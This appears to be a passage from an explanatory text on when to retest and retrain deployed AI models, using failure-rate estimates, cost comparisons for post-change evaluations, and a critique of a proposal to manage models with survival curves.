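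Applied strictly, this view leaves an operator with very little evidence. Ten deployments of a version that lasts 42 days provide only 420 deployment-days. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.007 per day and the re-evaluation interval is 33 days, so no such version could be given a longer one. Retesting only the parts affected by an update, as Pan and colleagues suggest, is more practical. The operator can also use the failure rate of earlier versions as a starting assumption for the new one, though an unusual update may not resemble its predecessors.

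Some changes don't justify a full evaluation. If the operator already tests every 40 days, a failure caused by a change will last about 20 days on average before the next test, which costs $100,000 at $5,000 a day. A $20,000 evaluation straight after the change is therefore worthwhile only if the change has more than a one-in-five chance of causing a failure. A $500 check that would catch the failure is worthwhile at a chance of one in 200. If only one in ten drift alarms is genuine, the operator should respond with the $500 check and run the full evaluation only if the check finds something. A catastrophe would cost far more than $5,000 a day, so changes that could cause one should be evaluated at a much lower chance of failure.

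Good triggers can lengthen the calendar interval but don't replace it. Suppose five of the nine failures in the example came from updates, and a test after each update would have caught them at once. The other four failures give a rate of 0.0022 per day and an interval of 60 days, but with so few failures the range for that interval is wide, from about 38 to 115 days. The operator would then test after every significant change and whenever 60 days had passed without a full test.

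Retraining can also be scheduled by date or triggered by a score, but it needs a stronger justification than a test because it changes the model. Take the five models from the earlier example, which start with accuracies between 86% and 94% and lose half a point a month. Suppose retraining restores the starting accuracy and the operator wants to keep every model at 81% or above. A common schedule has to suit the weakest model, so it retrains all five every ten months, or six retrainings a year. Retraining each model when its own score reaches 81% takes fewer than four a year. This saving depends on regular tests, which must be cheap compared with retraining. A common schedule could be better if the tests are expensive or the correct answers take months to arrive, as they do for a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay.

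### Survival curves for AI models

Kundalia and Kavida (2025), in *AI Asset Survival in the Age of Exponential Tech*, propose that companies manage AI models as airlines manage aircraft, with a survival curve for each model. The curve would give the probability that the model still performs acceptably at a given age. Managers could use it to budget for retraining, decide which models need attention first and plan when to retire them. The proposal concerns specialised models that a company runs itself, such as fraud detectors, and does not fit any curves to data.

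Kundalia and Kavida count a model as failed if it performs worse than before or if a better one makes it obsolete. Their main examples are of obsolescence. Applications built on GPT-3 lost their appeal when GPT-4 arrived, although GPT-3 worked as well as ever. A curve that combines the two kinds of failure may be useful for budgeting, but it would be a poor guide to safety tests. If a company replaces a working fraud detector with a better one, a study of failures should treat the old model as a censored observation.

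They also argue that survival analysis could have helped companies anticipate the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the warning signs they list, such as frequent releases by AI vendors and changes in benchmark rankings, come from watching the market, not from a survival curve. They concede elsewhere that few survival curves could have predicted the leap in language models, and they recommend using the curves for general direction alongside other kinds of planning.

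To build such a curve, a company would need most of the records in the procedure above: each model's performance threshold, start date, test dates and results, use, and version history, including for models that never failed. It would also need dozens of failures to tell a mildly rising hazard from a constant one. Kundalia and Kavida acknowledge that companies often lack data on specialised models, and suggest comparing them with similar past deployments or generating synthetic data. Past deployments could supply a rough failure rate, but synthetic failure times would only reproduce the β the company assumed when generating them.
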